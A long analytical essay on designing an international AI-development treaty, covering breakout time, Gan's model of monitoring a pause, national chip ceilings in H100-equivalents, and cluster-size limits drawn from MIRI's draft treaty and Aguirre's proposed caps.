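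Other parts of the IAEA's approach apply better to AI. When the IAEA estimates conversion times, it assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the bomb's other components. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a state has its training code, data and engineers ready on the day it breaks out. The IAEA also checks material more often when less work is needed to turn it into a weapon. Inspectors could likewise visit states with a nearly finished model more often than states with only chips.

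The third precedent comes from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating in the late 1980s. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment that separated three questions about cheating: whether the United States could collect the information, whether the violation would matter strategically, and whether countermeasures would be ready in time. Gan mentions no standard number of months. The answer to the last question depends on the violation and the available countermeasure, so officials have to judge each case.

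AI differs most from missiles on the question of strategic significance. A few hidden missiles would hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each, so the United States could tolerate discovering small violations late. In an agreement to prevent a particular dangerous model, a single violation could be decisive. The START test would then require countermeasures to work before the first forbidden training run ends.

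### A model of how much monitoring a shorter window needs

Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a follower quantifies the relationship between time and monitoring. If the leader discovers that the follower has secretly resumed, it plans to resume too. The follower is better off complying only if the leader would discover this soon enough.

The calculation begins with the time the follower needs to catch up. At the start of the pause this is 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, which closes roughly 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less to absorb, so the follower has to finish with its own slower research.

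The *response window* is the time in which a discovery is still useful:

response window = catch-up time − time the leader needs to restart

In the main example the leader can restart at once, so the window is also 12 months.

Gan then assigns a value to each outcome. A country that complies gets 2.5, one that cheats undetected gets 3.2, and one that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0. With these values, cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught within the window reaches about 32%. The model treats discoveries as random events with a constant monthly rate. A longer window gives them more time to happen, so the monitoring can be less intense:

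discoveries needed per month = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

For a 12-month window, the discovery rate is about 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

The cost of monitoring also limits how short the window can be. Before that cost, the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Gan sets the cost so that it equals this gain at 0.0556 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by that rate gives a *critical window* of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

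| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Within the 0.0556 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

*Results of Gan's illustrative example.*

Catch-up time falls because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles each year while compute quadruples. The follower's window drops below the critical value at month 18.9, even though neither country has advanced its AI.

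That date comes about four months earlier for each month the leader needs to restart. The agreement lasts until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, but if the price doubles, the countries never sign.

The time is much shorter between closely matched rivals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and an agreement would become possible again.

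If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead on the first day, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If cheating has to produce the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress before it matters, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement never starts.

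Deterrence in this model is also far from a guarantee. When monitoring is just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require a discovery rate of 0.192 a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence and over three times the rate either side would pay for. A government that fears its rival is reckless, or that its rival might misjudge its own interests, would want much more monitoring than the model prescribes.

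All of these figures are illustrative and come from a single-author working paper. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and states that there is no evidence to guide the values countries place on survival and strategic control. The six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The 6.89-month result is therefore unsuitable as a minimum for a real treaty. The inverse relationship between monitoring and time holds more generally, for any payoffs, as long as discoveries arrive at a steady random rate.

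Two of the model's assumptions about the response matter as much as its numbers. The first is that the leader has lost once the follower overtakes it. But in the main example, a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced stage first, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The second is that the leader's threat to restart is believable. In Gan's simulations, a race from the start has an 80% probability of catastrophe. If that figure replaces the lower one in the main example, the leader would rather do nothing than restart. The threat then becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from that point until month 10.4.

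### Whether a year suits AI

Resuming development would be a poor response to a breakout under equal chip ceilings. If two countries have the same chips and one starts a forbidden training run, a rival that notices after three months and starts its own will finish three months later. An effective response would therefore have to stop the first run. A strike on the data centre could do this within days of a decision, but if the violator has nuclear weapons, other governments may deliberate for months or refuse to strike at all. Slower measures such as economic sanctions would take much longer than the three months in the base case.

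Detection and confirmation could also be slow at first. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Outsiders can observe roughly how much computing and power infrastructure a country has, but cannot reliably tell what its chips are calculating. If a government denied inspectors access after a suspicious reading, other governments would have to decide how to respond with incomplete evidence.

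The parties to an AI agreement would not have the extra months that Iran would have needed to turn its material into a weapon. They would need a warning period longer than a year to have as much time to act as the Iran nuclear deal provided.

On the other hand, a breakout at full speed would be hard to hide. The state would have to take chips away from hospitals, companies and all other users to put every chip into one forbidden run. Those users would notice within days, and so would any inspectors on site. A state could avoid attention by diverting only a tenth of its chips, but the run would then take ten times as long. It is therefore very cautious to allow three months for detection and also assume that the state uses all its chips.

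Continuous monitoring and a response agreed in advance could shorten the warning period to six months. For example, the parties might allow half a month each for detection and confirmation, one month for a decision, two for the response and two as a margin. Each country could then keep twice as many chips as under a one-year period, or four times as many if the period were three months. Countries that depend on AI would find these higher limits easier to accept, and more of them might sign.

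A shorter warning period leaves less room for mistakes. In the six-month example, two extra months of argument about the evidence would use up the entire margin. A longer period requires the parties to give up more chips, but a shorter one depends on monitoring equipment that works and governments that keep their promises. Neither exists yet for AI, so a year looks like a reasonable minimum for the first years of an agreement. A year would be too short if the parties ruled out force and could use only sanctions.

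A margin of two months out of twelve is enough if the forbidden model takes a sixth less computation than the parties estimated, but no plausible margin would be enough if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. The parties have to deal with that uncertainty when they estimate endpoint compute.

Any warning period may stop being adequate while the agreement is in force. In Gan's example, the follower starts cheating at month 12 of a two-year pause, when its catch-up time has fallen to 8.61 months. If the leader discovers this ten months later, it has done so within the one-year limit that was adequate at the start of the pause, but about six weeks after the follower overtook it.

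The base case from the start of this section has the same problem, because its four steps take ten months, excluding the margin. Monthly inspections would cut the total to eight months, just under the 8.61 months available after one year of Gan's pause. After two years, only 5.74 months would be available, and the parties would have to cut more than two more months from confirmation, decision or response.

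Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time, ending the pause earlier or adding other safeguards. A ceiling on chips would stop the decline in Gan's model, but better algorithms would still shorten a breakout. A treaty could therefore require the parties to recalculate the breakout time at every review and compare it with how long detection and response take in practice. Inspectors and ministries could help measure this by timing themselves on a simulated violation. If the exercise took longer than the current breakout time, the parties would have to speed up their response or lower the ceilings.

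## Calculating the ceiling on chips

The simplest formula for a ceiling assumes that a state can start training on the day it breaks out. A fuller version takes off the time the state needs to get its chips ready:

ceiling = endpoint compute ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × time left for training)

time left for training = warning period − time needed to gather and connect the chips

Chip speed and utilisation are those of a single H100, as before. The subtraction accounts for the time a state may need to move chips or lay cable before it can start training. If the warning period is 12 months and this work takes two, ten months are left for training.

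### A ceiling for a model the size of Grok 4

As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the figure for GPT-4. There seem to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so Grok 4's figure has to stand in for the endpoint.

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses a utilisation rate of 40%, which gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one chip can contribute about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Dividing the endpoint by that gives 39,600 chips, or a ceiling of about 40,000 H100e. This assumes that the chips are ready on the first day and that the state has no stored model to build on. A stored model would lower the ceiling.

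For comparison, xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts (Pilz, Sanders et al., *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Its chips were H100s and H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed, so each counts as one H100e. At 40% utilisation, they would finish the run in about 72 days. If a country's only AI chips were those in Colossus, it would have to give up four fifths of them to lengthen its breakout time to a year.

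### What changes the result

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the main example | Ceiling (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic at twice the speed | 20,000 |
| 50% utilisation instead of 40% | 32,000 |
| Two months to gather and connect chips | 48,000 |
| Three-month warning period | 160,000 |
| Endpoint ten times lower | 4,000 |
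| Endpoint ten times higher | 400,000 |

*Illustration only: endpoint compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, 40% utilisation and a one-year warning period unless changed.*

At lower precision, a chip stores each number in fewer bits and processes more numbers per second. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), twice its 16-bit speed. The major AI laboratories now appear to use 8-bit formats widely for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Some steps of a training run may still need more bits, so the real speedup is probably less than double. But a state attempting breakout would choose the fastest method that worked, so the safer ceiling for this endpoint is closer to 20,000 chips than to 40,000.

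A chip's H100e count can also depend on the numerical precision at which its speed is measured. Epoch AI defines an H100e by 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft treaty uses 16-bit speed. For most chips the choice makes no difference, because halving the bits doubles their speed, as it does for the H100. But a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100e under the MIRI definition and half of one under Epoch AI's, so a country could keep twice as many of these chips under the 8-bit definition. The treaty has to name one definition and use the matching speed in the formula.

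Overestimating the preparation time does little harm under a one-year warning period but much more under a three-month one. Suppose negotiators allow two months for preparation and the state turns out to need none. Under a one-year warning period, its 48,000 chips finish training in ten months instead of 12. Under a three-month warning period, the same allowance leaves one month for training and raises the ceiling from 160,000 chips to about 480,000, so the state finishes in one month instead of three.

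Some evidence on preparation time comes from new installations. Berg and Ho note that xAI built Colossus in just over four months, when 16 months for a similar project would typically count as very impressive. Epoch AI assumes that new chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to use. A state in breakout, however, would mostly have chips that are already running. It could start training on its largest cluster on the first day and add others as engineers connected them. It could also lay the cable before the breakout and call it ordinary maintenance. Negotiators should probably set the preparation time at zero, unless inspectors can see that the chips are in crates or that the halls have no network between them.

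### Allowing for an unknown endpoint

The endpoint matters more than any of these changes. If the ceiling is based on the central estimate of the endpoint, there is an even chance that the true figure is lower, which would make the warning period shorter than intended. The parties can instead calculate the ceiling from a chosen *percentile*, a value that the endpoint has only a stated chance of falling below.

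Suppose their experts see a 10% chance that the endpoint is below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 50% chance that it is below 5 × 10²⁶ and a 90% chance that it is below 5 × 10²⁷. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the ceilings are as follows.

| Chance that breakout takes less than a year | Endpoint used (FLOP) | Ceiling (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 |
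| 25% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 12,000 |
| 10% | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 5% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 |

*Illustration only: invented expert opinions, other inputs as in the main example.*

Reducing the risk from 50% to 10% lowers each country's ceiling by nine tenths, or 36,000 chips. If the central estimate is right, the breakout time under the lower ceiling is ten years, and each country could have kept those 36,000 chips and still met the one-year guarantee. Reducing the risk from 10% to 5% removes another 1,900 chips, almost half of those remaining.

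Setting the ceiling from the average of the experts' estimates above would be a serious mistake. A few very high guesses pull the average up to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the central estimate. The resulting ceiling would be 200,000 H100e, the size of Colossus, and the chance of a breakout in less than a year would be about 80%.

Research that narrows the range of expert estimates would help more than negotiating over the percentile. If the experts' 10% and 90% values were a third of the central estimate and three times it, accepting a 10% risk would allow 13,000 chips instead of 4,000. Countries that want to keep more chips therefore have a reason to fund better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. They also have a reason to favour forecasters who give high estimates, so the parties would need to choose the experts jointly.

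If negotiators multiply together a cautious value for every input, they can end up with a lower ceiling than their accepted level of risk requires. Suppose they also see a 10% chance that chips train at more than twice the assumed speed. Combining the cautious values for the endpoint and the speed gives a ceiling of 2,000, at which the risk is between 5% and 6%. A calculation that draws both inputs at random many times gives a ceiling of about 3,600 for a 10% risk, because the two are unlikely to be bad at the same time.

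This works for things that nobody controls, but not for things the violator chooses, such as the arithmetic format. If a state knows how to train in 8-bit, the parties should not assign a 50% chance to its using 16-bit. They should assume it will use 8-bit and put that faster speed straight into the formula.

How much risk to accept is a political choice, as is the length of the warning period. There is a good argument for starting with a low ceiling, because the parties can raise it when the evidence improves but could not undo the training of a forbidden model. However, there might be no country willing to sign an agreement with a ceiling of 4,000 chips.

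### Failed runs and experiments

Endpoint compute covers only one successful run. Real developers use far more compute than that to get there, and counting it would raise the ceiling. If a state needed as much compute for experiments as for the final run, the total would be 10²⁷ FLOP and the one-year ceiling would double to 80,000 chips.

The argument for adding it is that large runs seldom work without rehearsal. Berg and Ho say that developers who scale up a great deal need scaling experiments and "derisking runs", which are trials meant to expose problems before the expensive run begins. They suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected and needed much more human effort. The size of developers' fleets also supports the argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough to finish a run the size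 of Grok 4's in just over eight days if it had stopped everything else. Some of that fleet was answering users' questions, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* confirms that research also uses a share.

But companies work this way when they are exploring, and a state planning a breakout could do much of the exploring beforehand. The MIRI draft permits training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the stand-in endpoint, so a state could legally carry out hundreds of small experiments and keep the results. It might also copy a method that another developer had published or that its spies had stolen. The first attempt also sometimes works, so if the parties double the ceiling because half of runs fail, the state would finish in six months half the time.

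The calculation should count only experiments that have to come after the breakout, which are mostly those too large to be legal. A single trial run at a tenth of the final size would add 10% to the endpoint and raise the ceiling to about 44,000 chips. If the chips then had to sit idle for two weeks while engineers studied the result, the parties could also subtract those two weeks from the training time, which would add fewer than 2,000 chips to the ceiling.

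Justifying even this small allowance requires showing that no competent team could skip the rehearsal. The Iran calculation relied on a similar allowance for rearranging cascades, but inspectors could physically examine those. An AI developer's need to rehearse is much harder to verify and shrinks as its staff gain experience, so the cautious allowance for experiments is zero.

### Which chips count

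A ceiling of 40,000 H100e for a year amounts to a budget of 480,000 chip-months. This suggests counting each chip in proportion to the share of the warning period during which the state could use it for the forbidden run.

Chips in hospitals, banks and universities count in full, because the government could requisition them on the first day. Chips in monitored halls also count in full, because cameras and inspectors help other governments notice a breakout sooner but don't slow the chips down once the inspectors have left.

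Idle chips count in full too, and there may be many of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate based on demand for AI services, finds that China's known uses require about 558,000 H100e. It assumes that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs, which gives a total of 2.8 million. An inspectorate that counted only busy chips would miss four fifths of such a fleet. This 20% is a different quantity from utilisation in the formula, which describes how hard a chip works during a run. Confusing the two would raise the ceiling from 40,000 to 80,000.

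Stored chips count for somewhat less than installed ones. If inspectors have sealed them in a warehouse and reinstalling them would take three months, the state could use them for nine months out of 12, so each counts as three quarters of a chip. A country with 30,000 chips installed could keep about 13,000 more in the warehouse, for a total of 43,000. Iran's stored IR-2m centrifuges show the risk of counting such equipment as zero. Chips on order are discounted the same way, so one that would arrive after six months counts as half a chip. A chip counts as zero only if inspectors have seen it destroyed or it has been moved permanently to another country.

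Chips abroad are harder to assign to a country, because the owner, the user and the chip itself can each be in a different one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. It therefore counts OpenAI as owning almost none, since its suppliers own nearly all the computing power it uses. This avoids double counting in a world total, but a treaty would have to count chips by who could use them in a breakout, and sometimes two states could use the same chips.

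Aolani Cloud, for example, rents computing power in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Aolani expects to have more than 48,000 AI chips in early 2027, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index*. Malaysia could seize these chips, so they should count in full against its ceiling. If ByteDance rented them all, China could use them until Malaysia or Aolani cut the connection. If the treaty required them to cut it and this took a month, China would have the chips for one twelfth of the year. Its count would then rise by 4,000, assuming each chip is as fast as an H100. Without that requirement, its count would rise by 48,000, which is more than the whole ceiling.

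Allies could also shorten the breakout time by pooling their chips. The formula gives every country the same ceiling, whatever its population, because a forbidden model takes as much computation in Luxembourg as in India. Five allies with 40,000 chips each could combine 200,000 and train a forbidden model in 72 days, as Colossus would. The parties could count close allies as one state with one ceiling, but the allies would then have to agree on how to share it. Without such a rule, the guarantee holds only against a country acting alone.

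The treaty also needs a definition of an AI chip, so that inspectors don't have to count every laptop. Scher and Thiergart suggest listing certain chips and excluding the rest, as US export controls do, and possibly excluding data centres that have only a few. They warn that training across many sites weakens the second exclusion. If sites with fewer than 500 chips were exempt, about 80 of them could hold another 40,000 chips and halve the breakout time. If the exemption covered only sites with 16 chips or fewer, 2,500 small businesses could hold the same number. The parties could keep such an exemption for convenience, provided they estimate how many chips it covers and subtract them from the ceiling.

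Between 2022 and June 2026, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch AI's figures. China's share therefore depends heavily on whether chips are counted individually or in H100e. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and one Nvidia GB200 as about 2.5.

Memory and networking, which the unit leaves out, can also matter a lot. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's research, gives the GB300, a close relative of the GB200, eight times the capacity of an H200 for running AI agents. A country that exchanged 40,000 H200s for 16,000 GB300s would stay at about 40,000 H100e but could run roughly three times as many agents. These figures are theoretical, and when Epoch tested one model on the GB300, the chip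 reached about half the calculated rate. The gap still matters for a breakout because part of training now consists of having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, which goes faster on chips that run models quickly. A treaty might need a second rating for such chips and count whichever was higher.

### Compared with what countries hold

Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers had sold a total of 20 million H100e of computing power by about the end of 2025. ChinaTalk also uses this figure in a separate supply-side count. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Applied to the total, those shares give about 14 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China.

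ChinaTalk's supply-side figure for China is higher, at 2.8 million (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), partly because it includes computing power that Chinese users rent abroad. It is more useful for setting a ceiling because it counts what China could use. It equals the demand-side estimate, but this is weak confirmation because that estimate depends on the 20% assumption, which comes from conversations and the range that others commonly propose. Assuming 30% would have produced 1.9 million.

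| Holder | Stock (H100e) | Multiple of the ceiling | Share it could keep | Time for the stand-in run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 14 million | 350 | 0.3% | 1 day |
| China | about 2.8 million | 70 | 1.4% | 5 days |
| World | about 20 million | 500 | – | – |

*Stocks are estimates for about the end of 2025. The other columns are illustrations that use the 40,000 ceiling and assume that all chips can work on one run.*

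The times in the last column are unrealistically short, because nobody has trained one model on millions of chips spread across a continent. Even if the network made the work ten times slower, the United States would need less than two weeks.

Some individual companies and data centres also exceed the ceiling. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which is 125 times what the whole United States could keep. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, about twice the ceiling. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

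The gap has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that rate in the first half of 2026, the world had about 32 million H100e by the end of June, or 800 times the ceiling. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped another 2 million H100e, enough for 50 countries to reach the ceiling.

These statistics are far too rough to enforce a ceiling of this size. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The gap between those two figures is about 33 times the entire ceiling, so the parties would need to count chips physically and find some way to deal with undeclared ones.

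The United States also could not keep today's AI services running under a limit of 40,000 H100e. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e to serve around a billion users and its own researchers. At the same ratio, 40,000 would serve about 23 million people and leave nothing for any other company. The true number could be a few times higher if no chips went to research, and newer chips run models more efficiently than the H100e figure suggests, but the limit would still be too low to serve today's users.

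A much larger endpoint would make the agreement far easier to accept. If the forbidden model took 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the United States could have kept all the chips it held at the end of 2025 and still had a breakout time of one year. China could have done the same with its 2.8 million chips if the model took 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, with about 27 million H100e. An agreement aimed at a model of that size would have a ceiling of about 16 million, which is 400 times the ceiling in the main example, entirely because the endpoint is larger. The ceiling would also fall every year as better algorithms lowered the endpoint.

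## Setting the largest permitted cluster

A national ceiling limits how many chips a country has, but not where it keeps them. Under the illustrative ceiling of 40,000 H100e, a government could put every chip in one hall, keep inspectors out and secretly train the forbidden model there. A cluster limit rules this out by capping the computing power of any unmonitored site. The cap therefore determines how long a single hidden site would need to finish a forbidden run.

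The cluster limit uses the same formula as the national ceiling, but with the chips at one site instead of the whole country's. If negotiators entered the same endpoint and warning period, they would get 40,000 chips again, and the cluster limit would add nothing. The limit has to be much smaller because other governments would know the day a state expelled inspectors, but not the day a hidden run started. It must make a secret run slow enough for somebody to find the site before the run finishes, and finding a small site could take years.

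### How 16 chips come to 730 days

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows at most the equivalent of 16 H100s at an unmonitored site. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach that training limit.

To finish the training run in 730 days, or about 63 million seconds, the cluster has to perform 1.59 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or about 990 trillion per chip. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips reach this speed using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 is half as fast, so it would have to run at its full rated speed, which no real training run achieves. With 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, the run would take four years.

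They call their settings "realistic but optimistic". The settings are optimistic about what a cheater could achieve, as they should be when used to set a limit. The draft also counts operations either in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can finish sooner but can't report a smaller run.

A second, lower threshold applies at 10²² FLOP, above which a developer needs approval and inspectors on site. Sixteen chips at an unmonitored site could reach it in 7.3 days, and only the ban itself would stop their owner from continuing to train for two years. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think the training that 16 chips can do in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk.

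The definition of a cluster matters almost as much as the size limit. Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. The draft also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, so a site could have only eight chips that matched the H100's speed but had twice its memory.

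### Why these two numbers

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers can only test a model after training it, and by then a dangerous one would already exist. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and inspectors can check it from outside.

There is no reliable way to estimate how many FLOP of training compute a dangerous capability requires. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, which relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but nobody knows what error corresponds to, for example, the ability to automate AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both have been improving quickly.

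The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess. It is somewhat below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), two models that were near the frontier in 2025. A 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost around a million dollars. MIRI believes that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, and compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

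Part of the gap allows for delay, because MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that would originally have taken 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the treaty began after two years, a model trained at the limit could therefore already be more capable than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B.

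One argument for a limit of 16 chips is that very few individuals own 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues point out. That many cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. Owning a few old games consoles would not break the rule.

The limit also depends partly on what inspectors can find. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because they are large and draw a lot of power, and intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, but they say it might have to fall to eight.

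MIRI elsewhere admits more bluntly that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected, and that it chose not to give ease of monitoring much weight. If inspectors can't reliably find a 16-chip site, they might not catch it during a two-year run, and MIRI expects that a halt might last for decades. For a single small site, safety would then depend mostly on MIRI's bet that a 10²⁴ FLOP model isn't dangerous.

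The bet is fairly good for 2025 algorithms, since models above that size were already in wide use, but it gets worse if secret research continues. The draft sets a stricter limit on further training of models that existed before the treaty, because their owners would be building on earlier training.

### The objection that 16 is too low

In an online discussion of the draft, a reader objected that the limit was far stricter than necessary. The largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about 1,981 years for such a run, far longer than any ban would last. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested aiming for about 50 years instead. A 50-year target would permit clusters of 64 H100s, even allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

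According to the draft's reply, most of the disagreement came from the endpoint. The draft's treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 500 times smaller than the run in the objection. The reply also recommended using the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves all the times in the reader's calculation. The table uses that speed for both endpoints.

| Chips on one site (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
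|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 6 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 16,000 | 18 hours | 1 year |

*Illustration only: 8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation, no improvement in algorithms.*

Both sides' calculations are correct, but they use different thresholds. A site with 64 chips could exceed the treaty's limit on training runs in six months, which is a reason to keep clusters smaller if that limit is right. If the danger starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, there is little reason to cap clusters at 64 chips, because even a thousand chips would take 16 years to reach that level.

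The reader's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is too small. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they reach a tenfold gain in about two years, not 50. The allowance would be reasonable only if the treaty's ban on research almost stopped progress. On the other hand, the reader's calculation ignores memory. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a frontier model would not fit on a cluster of 16 chips, so even 1,000 years is too short an estimate for training one there.

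The objection is persuasive that a lower limit would burden harmless work. Universities and small companies could do a great deal of such work with 64 chips, and under the draft they would have to move it into a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because the owners could still use their chips remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. If that works in practice, owners would mostly lose convenience and privacy under a limit of 16 instead of 64. Choosing 64 would be much worse if the dangerous endpoint turned out to be near 10²⁴.

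### Aguirre's higher caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes much looser limits. His *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, calls for caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. The first cap is 1,000 times the MIRI limit on training runs.

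The second cap limits the rate of computation when running a model. The essay's *Appendixes* define this rate as the computation that goes into the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, the rate is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed. It is meant to stop an AI system from thinking too fast or on too large a scale, even if its developer trained it legally.

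If the rate cap also applied to training, it would set a minimum time for the largest permitted run. Dividing the training cap of 10²⁷ operations by the rate cap of 10²⁰ operations per second gives ten million seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre does not claim this minimum, which is calculated only from the two caps. Making the same run take at least a year would require a rate cap about a third as high. Even then, a country could have several clusters at the cap.

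Aguirre links computing speed to training time when he sets a lower pair of thresholds, at which developers would have to start reporting. These are 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for operation. He notes that a cluster running at the second threshold, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s, would take several months to reach the first. High-speed clusters of that size would also need closer verification, and their chips would regularly need permission from a remote authority to keep running.

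Aguirre's caps are higher than MIRI's because he wants them only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop other dangerous systems unless it is quite low, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for those. When he wrote, his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was more than any developer had used for a model, so it would not have affected existing systems. He expects governments to adjust the cap and says that better algorithms might require a lower one.

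The United States has already used 10²⁰ operations per second as a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report single data centres with that theoretical capacity and fast internal networks, but did not limit their size. The American law firm Fenwick described the order in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* and warned that developers were learning to train models on separate, more loosely connected hardware, which might not trigger rules about single clusters.

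### Why the national total still matters

A state can evade a limit on each site by training one model across many, as in the earlier example of 20 data centres. The MIRI draft already forbade small groups of chips from working together, but such a ban is hard to enforce when each group looks legal by itself. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews the research and simulates training across many sites. This work led MIRI to add the memory cap to its definition of a cluster. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and makes the violator use five times as many sites.

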